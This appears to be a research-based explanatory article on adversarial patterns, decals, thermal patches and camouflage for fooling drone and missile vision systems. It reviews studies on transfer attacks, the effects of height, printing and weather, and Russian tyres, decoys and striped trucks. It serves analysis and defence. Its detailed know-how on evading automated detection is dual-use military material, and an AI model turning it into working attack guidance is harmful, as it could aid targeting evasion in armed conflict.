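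A designer can also build the limits into the pattern. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), started from fixed sets of camouflage colours and used a computer only to choose where each patch of colour should go. The results look like the angular "splinter" camouflage that armies already use. The researchers tested the patterns only on computer images of people and do not claim that they would hide a real soldier.

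### Attacking a model without having it

Woo and Lee assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the target model's design and weights and can compute its gradients. An army might obtain an enemy's model from a crashed drone. Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted target-recognition code in Russian Molniya drones. With a complete detector, an army could calculate patterns to fool that exact model.

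An attack made without a copy of the model is called a black-box attack. One approach is to submit many images to the model and adjust the pattern based on its outputs. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a study of defences against patches, mentions an attack that used this kind of trial and error. This might work against a commercial service, but it would be hard to send thousands of test images to a hostile drone.

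The other approach is to calculate the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting a set of handwritten digits in half and training a network on each half. When they altered digits just enough to fool the first network every time, the second misread only 5.9 per cent of them, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of about the same strength. When they made the changes about 40 per cent stronger on average, the second network misread 43 per cent, while equally strong noise still caused errors on less than 3 per cent. An attacker who relies on transfer should therefore expect to need a stronger pattern.

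Using several substitutes also reduces dependence on any one of them. Brown and colleagues calculated a patch on four networks together and tested it on a fifth. They also tried a printed patch on a commercial recognition app it was not designed for, where it had some effect, but only when it filled much of the picture.

The camouflage from Fraunhofer IOSB worked against several versions of the YOLO detector, although the researchers had calculated it using only one. Compared with uncalculated patterns in the same colours, it lowered the detectors' average precision, a combined accuracy score between 0 and 1, by about 0.37, with drops ranging from 0.18 for the most resistant version to 0.51 for the least. All the detectors belonged to one family and were trained on the same public collection of photographs, which probably helped the camouflage transfer. The result is a good reason not to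 assume that an enemy cannot guess the weaknesses of a public YOLO model. It is weaker evidence about a detector that an army has trained on its own secret footage.

Goodfellow and colleagues think an altered image that fools one model can fool others because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights. When a deep network and a much simpler one both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. The networks would agree far less often if their errors came from quirks of each network.

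### Why does the weakness exist?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there was no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. The mechanism affects how far better engineering can solve the problem, since it may be easier to repair a flaw in a network than to stop it from using information that really helps it recognise trucks.

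The oldest of the main explanations extends the truck arithmetic to whole networks. Engineers build networks largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because these networks are easier to train. Small pushes therefore add up much as they do in a simple weighted sum. The one-step method treats the network as if it were linear, so the fact that it works supports this explanation.

But linearity alone does not always produce adversarial examples. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites work by Tanay and Griffin, who found types of image for which even a linear classifier has none. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a network is linear around each image by dividing the space of possible images into regions where the network is exactly linear. An image and its altered version lay in different regions,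 and the network's slope changed more often in the attack direction than in a random one. This refutes the claim that the network is strictly linear around each image. It leaves open a looser version of the claim, because a score's slope can change many times between the two images while the score keeps falling.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature f as any number that one can compute from an image. Let y be +1 for a truck and −1 for anything else. Then a feature is

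- useful if E[y·f(x)] > 0, so that on average it points to the right label;
- robust if E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0, so that it still does after the most harmful small change.

A fine texture that is more common in pictures of trucks might be useful for recognizing them but not robust. Ordinary training rewards anything that improves accuracy, so the network learns to use the texture even though people can't see it and a faint pattern can reverse it.

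Their best evidence comes from an experiment on small photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class for each photograph at random, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the photographs just looked mislabelled. But a fresh network trained on them classified normal photographs correctly 63.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given about 10 per cent. The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information about what dogs or trucks look like. This would also explain transfer, because separate networks can learn the same fragile features from similar data.

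Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0 per cent. They then deliberately made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not other copies of it trained from different random starting points. A network trained only on these examples scored 11.3 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Crawford and colleagues call such examples bugs because they exploit a quirk of one network and contain almost no true information about the data.

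Most bugs also stop working when the image changes slightly. After small random crops, rotations and colour shifts, the attacked network labelled about 86 per cent of them correctly again, whereas 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label. A printed pattern has to withstand at least that much variation, and often has to fool a model its designer has never had access to. Bugs can't do either, so a pattern that works on a real vehicle most likely depends on fragile features that many models share.

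Averaging the changes calculated on many different networks can make some of those features visible. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), this cancelled the noise and revealed shapes that people could recognise, including a frog.

Neither account explains how a fragile feature in one part of a picture can affect an apparently unrelated decision. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) think this happens because a network represents more features than it has independent dimensions to keep them apart, which researchers call superposition. The features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Ordinary pictures activate few features at a time, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate many at once. In one of their attacks,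 which made the network classify a truck as a car, the change also weakened the evidence for "horse" and strengthened it for "ship".

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the crowding in small artificial networks. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also varied how strongly the features in the training data occurred together. When the features were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred between them. When the features were strongly related, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. These were toy networks, and Stevinson and colleagues say only that crowding is enough to cause the weakness, not that it is always the cause.

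These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Near-linearity explains how small changes to an image add up, fragile features explain which changes work on many models, and crowding explains why the changes look like meaningless noise. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the last two. A network trained on adversarial examples abandons fragile features, so it has fewer features to fit in and becomes less crowded. For a physical pattern, the fragile-feature account has the most direct support, because it rests on experiments with real photographs and predicts that a pattern made to fool one model will also fool others.

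### Calculated or merely unfamiliar?

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about an image that nobody has computed to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise, which was unlike anything in the training data, to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half in 98 per cent of cases, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 93 per cent. Humphreys explains the striped Russian trucks in a similar way, with paint alone making them unlike the training images.

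Unfamiliar patterns give the attacker less control over the error than calculated patterns, whose designer chooses the error and can check it on a model first. When Goodfellow and colleagues repeated the test with a network trained on small photographs, about half of its false reports were of frogs and none were of trucks, ships or aircraft. An army that paints its trucks at random can't know in advance whether a drone will miss them, classify them as buses or detect them as usual.

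Researchers test whether calculation adds anything by comparing a calculated pattern with an uncalculated one of the same size in the same place. In Woo and Lee's test, random patches lowered the detector's scores by 29 per cent on a car's roof and 21 per cent around the car, while calculated patches lowered them by 73 and 86 per cent. Some of the harm therefore came from covering or surrounding the car with anything unusual, but most of it came from the calculation. In the most successful of the camouflage tests at Fraunhofer IOSB, a detector's average precision was 0.70 on people in uncalculated patterns and 0.26 on people in calculated ones with the same colours. Giving the calculated patterns a different set of colours removed most of the effect.

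An analyst can't tell from a photograph whether a strange paint scheme was calculated to fool a detection model. The analyst would have to run it through a detector alongside random stripes of the same width and colour. Even if the scheme fooled the detector no more often than the stripes did, it might have been calculated for a different model. The distinction matters once the drone's developers have retrained their model, because the other side can recalculate such a pattern against the new version, but only if it can obtain that model or a close enough substitute.

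## Do deceptive patterns survive printing, distance and weather?

Some deceptive patterns still work when printed and seen at short range. A printed sheet on a car's roof has sharply lowered a detector's scores with the camera 40 metres up, and in one set of recordings with it 60 metres up. The effect usually fades as the camera climbs or sees the pattern at a slant. In most of the tests, the attacker had a complete copy of the detector. The evidence about rain, fog and snow comes only from simulated images.

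### A patterned car from above

Woo and Lee tried their calculated patterns mainly on a sheet of about a square metre on the car's roof and on three long strips on the ground around the car. Their white-box target was YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that they had trained further on overhead images of cars.

They digitally pasted each pattern into test images and measured how far the detector's object score fell. This score is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object.

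average reduction = mean of (s − s′) ÷ s

Here s is a car's score without the pattern and s′ is its score with the pattern. Outdoors, they could not film the same scene twice in identical light from an identical position, so they compared averages:

score ratio = mean score in frames with the pattern ÷ mean score in frames without it

An effective pattern has a high reduction or a low ratio.

On the computer, the strips did better, with an average reduction of 85.51 per cent, compared with 72.59 per cent for the roof sheet. These reductions are roughly equivalent to ratios of 0.14 and 0.27, where a lower ratio means a larger reduction. Outdoors, from about 40 metres up, the roof sheet did better, with ratios between 0.197 and 0.343, while the strips gave 0.429 and 0.748. The roof sheet therefore lost almost none of its effect outdoors, while the strips lost between a third and 70 per cent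 of theirs.

Woo and Lee think the strips on the ground work by changing the scenery that the detector associates with cars, which requires exact placement. The strips are useless once the car drives away. A sheet on the roof stays aligned with the car as it moves, and its ratios on moving cars were still 0.286 and 0.343.

In footage from a real drone at about 60 metres, the roof sheet gave ratios of 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746, with different cars and lighting. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector reports anything above 0.5. At the lowest ratio, the car would score 0.19 and the detector would miss it. At the highest, it would score 0.67 and the detector would still report it.

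The outdoor results include no random pattern for comparison. In the computer tests, a random roof sheet lowered scores by 29 per cent, so part of the outdoor effect probably comes from any bold sheet on the roof. The caption to the outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the recordings may be several years older than the paper.

The outdoor recordings covered sun and shade but not bad weather. In the computer tests, the roof pattern remained effective under simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light. These conditions alone cut the detector's overall accuracy from 56.2 to 34.2 per cent, and adding the pattern cut it further, to about 7 per cent.

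Calculating the patterns with simulated weather did not help by Woo and Lee's main measure, even in test images that included such weather. In those images, the roof pattern calculated without weather reduced scores by 64 per cent, while the one calculated with it reduced them by 54 per cent. Measured by the detector's overall accuracy, simulating weather did help, as it did in ordinary images.

### What ink and height take away

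A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, September 2026) measured this loss by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The printed colours were about 46 per cent less vivid than those requested. The study then calculated decals for vehicle roofs, some using only the printable colours and others using a standard set of screen colours, and tested them in a computer-rendered city.

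The loss of colour did not consistently weaken the decals. The printable decals were clearly stronger against three of the eleven models and clearly weaker against three others. The choice of hues had a larger effect. Against one model, success rates ranged from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent across three sets of colours that differed in hue but had the same number of colours and nearly the same lightness and vividness.

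*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* reports a similar sensitivity. When the researchers lightened a single dark green in one pattern, the detector's average precision rose by about 0.17. Dust or fading could therefore weaken even a perfectly printed pattern, although neither study tested this.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared each calculated decal with an uncalculated one of the same size. Four detectors missed between 2.9 and 6.8 per cent of the vehicles they had found before when the decals were calculated, and between 1.1 and 4.9 per cent when they were not. The difference was never more than 2.6 percentage points. The decals worked far better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and the difference reached 60 points for one of these. Drones mostly use detectors, so the detector results matter more here.

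Height weakens a pattern because the camera has fewer pixels with which to record it. The number of pixels across an object is

n = f × L ÷ d

where L is the object's width, d is its distance and f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. The simulated camera had an f of about 711, so a 2-metre decal was 57 pixels wide from 25 metres and only 24 from 60 metres. Any finer detail blurs into its surroundings.

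The segmentation model that Shrestha and colleagues used to calculate the decal failed on 69 per cent of vehicles when the camera looked almost straight down from 19 to 30 metres, but on only 18 per cent from 30 to 40 metres and 4 per cent from above 50 metres. The decal also worked less often when the camera viewed it at a slant. Across all heights, it succeeded in 29 per cent of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, in 4 per cent at 40 to 50 degrees, and never beyond 60 degrees. These rates come from only three test vehicles, so the trend is more reliable than any one figure.

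A decal is also weaker because it must work on many vehicles and in many scenes. Shrestha and colleagues calculated a separate pattern for each of 24 images, with no limit on colour. All of them succeeded, erasing on average 47 per cent of the vehicle outside the area they covered. A single pattern for all vehicles succeeded on 58 per cent of the same images and erased 6.5 per cent outside its own area. A picture in which a pattern makes a vehicle vanish is therefore weak evidence that a decal would work, unless the same pattern also works on other pictures.

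Their physical test was much smaller and involved no drone. They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, from distances that made the models look as large as real vehicles seen from a drone. In the 21 pairs where the equivalent drone height was within the range they had simulated, the detector found the vehicle in every photograph, with or without the decal.

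Zero successes in 21 attempts do not prove that the true success rate is zero. If the rate were 13.3 per cent, the chance of 21 failures would still be 5 per cent (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05), so Shrestha and colleagues give 13.3 per cent as an upper bound. The result is compatible with the 12.1 per cent they found in simulation for views from nearly overhead.

The bound may also be too low because it treats the 21 pairs as independent, although they came from only seven camera positions. Seven independent failures would give a bound of about 35 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues say their bound does not apply to full-size vehicles outdoors.

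### Camouflage for vehicles and people

A drone that approaches at a shallow angle sees much more of a vehicle's sides than of its roof. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) calculated camouflage for the whole vehicle. They searched for the viewing angles, distances and lighting in which their pattern did worst, and focused on improving it there rather than on maximizing its average performance. In a driving simulator, the camouflage lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 0.53 to 0.02.

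One deceptive pattern was designed with driverless cars in mind, and the farthest simulated camera was only 20 metres away. The physical test used a 1:24 scale toy car photographed from 20 to 50 centimetres, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. Average precision fell from 0.91 to 0.28, but the test did not use a drone.

The toy car did provide good evidence about the effect of light. One competing pattern reduced average precision to 0.23 in normal light but only to 0.82 in dim light, which made it nearly useless there. The pattern from Lou and colleagues reduced it to 0.18 in normal light and 0.36 in dim light. An army that tested the competing pattern only in normal light would badly overestimate its protection in dim light.

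In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did use a real drone to film a person outdoors, in different poses and at different distances, wearing a shirt and trousers printed with a calculated pattern. They conclude that the clothing still fooled several detectors as the view changed. They do not give the drone's height, and they report no comparison with ordinary clothes, so it is hard to know how much the pattern contributed. They calculated the pattern for cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, which is closer to the view from a low hill than from overhead.

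In their computer tests, which are easier to interpret, the pattern hid people from Faster R-CNN, the detector they had used to calculate it, in 93 per cent of cases. A version not trained for several distances hid them in 59 per cent.

Yan and colleagues wanted to fool people as well as machines, so they kept the pattern close to standard military colours. They write that it reduces detection by human observers, but they report no test with people. Their only evidence is a score for how well the colours match the surroundings, which rose from 64 to 75 per cent. It is still unknown whether a pattern strong enough to mislead a drone can also go unnoticed by a soldier watching the drone's video.

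### Patterns in heat

Many drones carry thermal cameras, which record the heat that surfaces give off and detect little of their printed colours. A pattern must have areas that emit different amounts of heat to mislead these cameras. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, made such patches at China's National University of Defense Technology and tested them on real people. Indoors, at 2 to 8 metres, the detector missed the person in 94 per cent of frames.

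Outdoors, the background made a large difference. The general patch succeeded in 82 per cent of frames among vegetation and 53 per cent in a city. A version for the countryside succeeded in 91 per cent of frames there but only 31 per cent in the city. A version for the city reached 80 per cent in the city and 69 per cent in the countryside. Chen and colleagues think that foliage and buildings activate different parts of the network, so a patch has to interfere with whichever parts dominate in the scene.

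They then built a panel of 24 small elements that can each change how much heat they emit, so the wearer can switch patterns. With the right pattern, the panel succeeded in 82 per cent of frames in the countryside and 56 per cent in the city, compared with 69 and 42 per cent with the wrong pattern. Switching therefore helped, but in the city the panel was much less effective than the best fixed patch.

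Chen and colleagues describe these devices as useful on the battlefield but do not report filming them from a drone. They also tested beyond 15 metres and say the same trends held, but a drone would normally be much farther away when it first has to find a person.

### How well has RAND's judgement held up?

Before the 2026 studies, the US research organisation RAND had concluded that patterns for hiding objects posed less risk to the US military than academic work implied. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, gave two main reasons: an attacker needs a lot of information about the target system, and a pattern would have to be impractically large to work from a realistic distance.

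To test how much the information matters, researchers attacked a simple network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. Before the attack, the network was right 73 per cent of the time.

| What the attacker had | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

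Even the least informed attacker did a great deal of damage, so secrecy gave little protection in this test. It mainly made the attack more work, because an attacker without the training data has to collect and label a substitute. But the test altered every pixel of an image file, which isn't possible with a physical object such as a truck.

Patterns confined to an object seem to depend more on knowing which detection model they have to fool. In computer tests by Yan and colleagues, a clothing pattern calculated using YOLOv8 hid people from that detector in 67 per cent of cases, but from YOLOv9 in only 14 per cent. Chen and colleagues' thermal patch succeeded 81 per cent of the time against YOLOv5 and 24 per cent against YOLOv8. Lou and colleagues' vehicle camouflage, calculated using YOLOv3, only reduced the average precision of DINO, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.90 to 0.74.

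Patterns transferred much better between closely related models. The clothing pattern that Yan and colleagues calculated on Faster R-CNN worked slightly better against Mask R-CNN, which extends the same design, than against Faster R-CNN itself. An attacker may therefore not need the exact model, but does need to guess its family correctly. These results give more support to RAND's advice to protect model parameters and training data than RAND's own experiment did.

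RAND based its argument about size on a field test in which Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep across a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). They had full knowledge of the three detectors, and on the computer their patterns reduced detection almost to zero. In the real footage, the patterns caused errors, such as two boxes drawn on the Jeep instead of one, but only up to a height of about 100 feet (30 metres). Above that, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns.

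From this they estimated that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to work against a distant surveillance aircraft, and concluded that vehicles could not carry useful patterns on their roofs. The first claim still looks sound for an aircraft that flies at 25,000 feet and may be 250 kilometres away. The second is too broad, because Woo and Lee's roof sheet was only about a square metre and greatly lowered the scores from 40 metres and sometimes from 60. The limit depends on the camera, the detector and the pattern, so it is not always 30 metres.

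But Shrestha and colleagues found the same steep decline with height, and almost no effect on detectors. The newer studies therefore make it plausible that a roof pattern could work against a low-flying drone, but they don't show that it would work reliably. No 2026 result gives a good reason to expect a roof pattern to work from several hundred metres.

RAND also warned that simpler tricks are often cheaper and more effective. When Zhang and colleagues tested software that identifies speakers, a calculated disturbance to the recording lowered the share of correct answers from 82 to 70 per cent, while reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent. The comparison was somewhat unfair, since the disturbance was designed to fool transcription software. Still, simple tricks such as nets and tarpaulins keep working when the enemy changes detectors.

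### What a pattern needs in the field

A pattern has to be visible to the camera before the drone makes its decision. With the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, a 2-metre pattern is less than 3 pixels wide from 500 metres, the distance at which the Lupynis drone's software takes over, so it cannot hide a truck from there. If the pattern starts to work at 60 metres, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour is by then about two seconds from impact and already heading for the truck. A longer lens would make the pattern visible from farther away, but it would also let the drone recognise the truck sooner.

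The pattern also has to be seen from an angle its designer allowed for. A patterned sheet on the roof may help against a drone circling overhead, but it does much less against one approaching at a shallow angle. Covering the sides as well addresses this, but whole-vehicle camouflage has so far succeeded only in simulations and toy-car tests.

The light and background have to resemble the conditions for which the designer calculated and tested the pattern. This is easier to achieve for a parked launcher than for a supply truck that leaves a forest in the morning and enters a town at dusk. The designer also needs the enemy's current model or a closely related one.

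Even a successful pattern has to keep working from frame to frame. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if a pattern failed in only 1 per cent of video frames, the detector would find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. Neighbouring frames look alike, so those detections would probably come in clusters, and the vehicle might stay hidden for longer than the average suggests. But software that stores a target's last known position needs only a few detections to keep following it.

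Finally, a deceptive pattern works only if nothing else gives the vehicle away. A printed pattern does not hide the vehicle from radar, and a person watching the video may notice a bold one. Calculated patterns are therefore most likely to work against a cheap drone that searches on its own with a single camera, flies low and uses a detector that the defender has already captured.

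## What have armies done in war to fool machine vision?

Russia has laid tyres on its bombers, painted images of aircraft on empty concrete and striped its supply trucks. Most of the public evidence about deceiving machine vision in war comes from these cases. Photographs show that Russian forces did all three, but their reasons are less certain, and nobody has published a measurement of whether any of it worked.

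### Tyres on bombers

On 28 August 2023 a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres spread over its wings and the top of its fuselage. Tu-160 bombers at the base had them too. Engels-2 is about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, and Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked it repeatedly. The practice soon spread to smaller aircraft. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* matched a photograph from a Russian Telegram channel to a 6 September satellite image that appears to show tyres on a strike aircraft near Voronezh.

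Some observers thought the tyres were cheap armour against small drones. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested instead that they could break up a bomber's heat outline and confuse cruise missiles that compare camera images with stored ones. Ukraine had by then received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles, which find their targets with infrared cameras, and reports were emerging of a Ukrainian missile, the Neptune, with a similar seeker. These seekers emit nothing and radio jamming does not affect them, so changing the aircraft's appearance is one of the few cheap defences left. The timing fits both explanations, because the drone attacks had also begun before the tyres appeared.

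A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on top of a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported the remark as American confirmation of Russia's purpose.

The transcript of the event, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), supports a weaker claim. Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" while explaining why the people who search through military imagery should be able to retrain their own models. She did not mention Russia in that passage, and she described no test and no missile. Her remark is decent evidence that tyres cause trouble for software that looks for planes in pictures, but poor evidence of what Russian commanders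 intended. It provides no evidence that tyres have ever caused a missile to miss a bomber.

### Matching a stored picture

Moore was talking about trained models, but the missiles in The War Zone's theory use image-matching seekers. This kind of seeker carries reference pictures and searches its camera's view for something that resembles one of them closely enough.

Suppose the reference picture divides a bomber, seen from above, into 100 squares, each warm or cool, and the seeker accepts any object that matches at least 80 of them. A bare bomber matches 95. If tyres placed on it reverse 25 of those, only 70 match and the seeker rejects the bomber. Real seekers compare images in more complicated ways but have a similar weakness. A simple remedy is for the attacker to photograph the bomber with its tyres on and load the new picture before the next launch, which works until the ground crew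 moves the tyres.

A trained detector has no single reference picture, so it might ignore a few tyres, or it might fail because it relied on the smooth surface of the wing. Nobody can tell which without testing it. Retraining a detector also takes longer than replacing a picture, and Moore worried that an enemy could counter six months of retraining overnight by putting something else on the wings.

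SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has never said whether the tyres work. Their continued use would be only weak evidence that they do, because even a small chance of saving one bomber would justify the effort for a base commander who already has old tyres.

### Aircraft painted on concrete

Engels-2 also had decoy Tu-95s, painted in silhouette on the tarmac next to a real one covered in tyres. At a Russian naval base, a painted submarine appeared with a fake sail, the tower on top of the hull. According to The War Zone, both decoys were most likely meant to draw missiles away from real targets, and the new paint schemes that some Black Sea Fleet ships received in 2023 may have had a similar purpose.

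Tyres and silhouettes could reinforce each other. In the example above, the real bomber, covered in tyres, matches the reference picture on 70 squares. If a silhouette matches on 85, a seeker that picks the best match will dive onto the painted concrete, even though an uncovered bomber would have matched better still. But an infrared camera will detect the silhouette only if the paint is warmer or cooler than the concrete around it. A painted shape is also flat, which may be why someone built a sail for the submarine silhouette.

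According to The War Zone, Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has. The US Air Force doubts that simple decoys would fool a better-equipped enemy. General David Allvin, then its chief of staff, said in August 2024 that "you can't just put [up] an inflatable F-35" because advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. He wanted decoys that imitate a real aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", which would include things like crews and fuel trucks coming and going.

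Allvin had in mind deceiving an intelligence service, which is harder to fool than a missile. A missile has a view of the airfield for a few seconds through one camera, whereas an intelligence service can watch it for weeks with satellites, radar and intercepted signals, and use software to look for anything that doesn't fit. A painted bomber that never moves might fool the missile but would have little chance of fooling the service.

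### Stripes on trucks

The first reports of a striped Russian truck came at the end of May 2026. *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* (Khomenko) cites one from 30 May about a KamAZ, a common Russian heavy truck. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two patterns on KamAZ and Ural heavy trucks. One had roughly straight zebra stripes and the other had swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered almost the whole vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

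RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might mean the patterns were already evolving. But photographs of both patterns circulated within days of each other, which left hardly any time for Ukraine to adapt to the first and for Russia to respond. Different workshops with different ideas would explain the variety just as well.

The purpose of the stripes is better documented than that of the tyres, because Russian sources stated it. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (www1.ru, 2026) reported that the stripes help conceal a vehicle's real contours from optical systems, and that the KamAZ was painted to counter the Hornet. The article credited this to "available information" and named no officer or unit. The explanation is still easy to believe, since bold white stripes on a dark green truck are unlikely to be meant to hide it from people.

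Truck losses gave Russian forces good reason to try to fool machine vision. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) cites an open-source monitoring project that counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May, or about three a day. From 21 May the authorities restricted cargo traffic on the main road to Crimea.

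### What dazzle did at sea

Press reports quickly compared the trucks to First World War warships painted in "dazzle" patterns. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle painting in 1917 to reduce losses to German submarines. Blocks of strongly contrasting colour broke up a ship's form, which made it harder for an observer at a periscope to judge the ship's range, course and speed.

Those judgements mattered because a torpedo of the time could not correct its aim. A ship moving at 10 knots covers about 300 metres in a minute, so the submarine had to aim at where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived. Misjudging the ship's heading could be enough to make the torpedo miss. Dazzle did not hide the ship, and Charter 97 claims that painted ships were more visible and came under attack more often, though it gives no figures.

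The striped trucks resemble dazzle-painted ships mostly in appearance, though Newdick sees the same basic principle at work. A drone can correct its course until impact, so it has much less need to predict where a truck will be in a minute. The stripes can help only if they keep the software from recognising a truck at all, and Wilkinson's paint never had to prevent recognition. Dazzle's results at sea are therefore almost no guide to how well the stripes work on trucks in occupied Ukraine.

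### Would the stripes fool a drone?

Humphreys and De Cubber, the two specialists who spoke to RFE/RL, think the paint could work. Humphreys repeats his out-of-distribution argument in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), saying an AI shown a striped truck "may not realize what it is looking at".

De Cubber went further and said that patterns missing from the training data would "certainly" affect the detector's performance. He added that military detectors may be especially easy to disrupt because their developers deliberately keep them narrow, so that a detector trained on military buses does not also count school buses as targets. A narrow detector may depend heavily on a few cues, such as forest-green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles. White paint can cover both, so a detector kept narrow to protect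 civilians may also miss the striped truck.

Neither man reported a test on the Hornet's software. The closest published measurement is the 29 per cent drop in scores that random roof patches caused in Woo and Lee's computer tests. A drop of that size would usually leave a clearly visible truck above the detection threshold. Painting the whole truck might lower scores more than a roof patch does, but stripes seem more likely to delay recognition, or sometimes prevent it, than to make trucks invisible to the software.

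Several Russian war bloggers expected even less. The channel Military Informant thought the stripes were unlikely to affect current algorithms, but said this could only be settled in practice. Another channel, Two Majors, joked that they could help only if the KamAZ were driving in a herd of zebras. It said it had shown the camouflage to the AI services Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and that they easily recognised the truck and the attempt to disguise it.

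This was at least a test, but of the wrong kind of model. Gemini and Grok are large general-purpose models that run in data centres and have learned from enormous collections of images and text. A drone's detector is usually much smaller, must process each frame in a fraction of a second and may have learned only a short list of military targets. The result shows that the stripes leave enough of the truck visible for a capable enough model to recognise it. If that is right, the paint will become less useful as better models fit onto drones. Two Majors also asserted that the Hornet's "more primitive" vision copes with the stripes, but it based that claim only on the drone's technical equipment.

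The blogger Kirill Fedorov raised the simpler objection that the paint is useless against a drone under manual control. Newdick agrees that it has value only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike, which would seem to make the stripes pointless.

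The stripes could still help if operators rely on software to find targets. The Hornet reportedly lets an operator choose an object that the software may already have flagged, and one operator could oversee several drones at once. An operator watching several video feeds will tend to look at what the software flags. If it doesn't flag the striped truck, the operator may never look closely enough to notice the stripes. But an operator who does look will spot the truck more easily than an ordinary green one.

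Much also depends on the drone's cameras, because thermal cameras detect heat and a truck that has been driving for hours has a hot engine whatever its colour. Newdick says infrared sensors may have no trouble with the patterns, especially at longer wavelengths. In RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), Reynolds, an analyst at the British think tank, leaves the question more open. He thinks the outcome depends on how good the sensors and algorithms are, how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage.

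The most serious risk for Russia is that Ukraine could train its drones to look for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, Newdick writes, so a drone could treat them as hostile by default. The paint would then let the drone tell army trucks from civilian ones on a shared road, which is one of the attacker's hardest problems. Russia could keep changing the patterns, and Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be for developers to keep up. But a model trained on enough different patterns might learn to treat any truck with bold black-and-white markings as a target.

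### Nobody has published a count

Ukrainian officers say the paint doesn't work. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, promises to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". The Azov officer who described the road campaign also said that strange paint had not been effective. Neither gave figures, and both would have reason to say this even if the paint were causing them trouble. Brave1's spokesman declined to discuss specifics, saying only that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage.

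There appears to be no public count of strikes on painted and unpainted trucks. Such a count would also be easy to misread without knowing how many trucks of each kind used the road. Suppose 1,000 trucks use a road in a month and drones destroy 60, of which three have painted stripes. If 50 of the 1,000 trucks were striped, the drones destroyed 6 per cent of the striped trucks and 6 per cent of the others, so the paint made no difference. If 200 were striped, the losses were 1.5 per cent and 7.1 per cent, and the paint seems to have worked very well.

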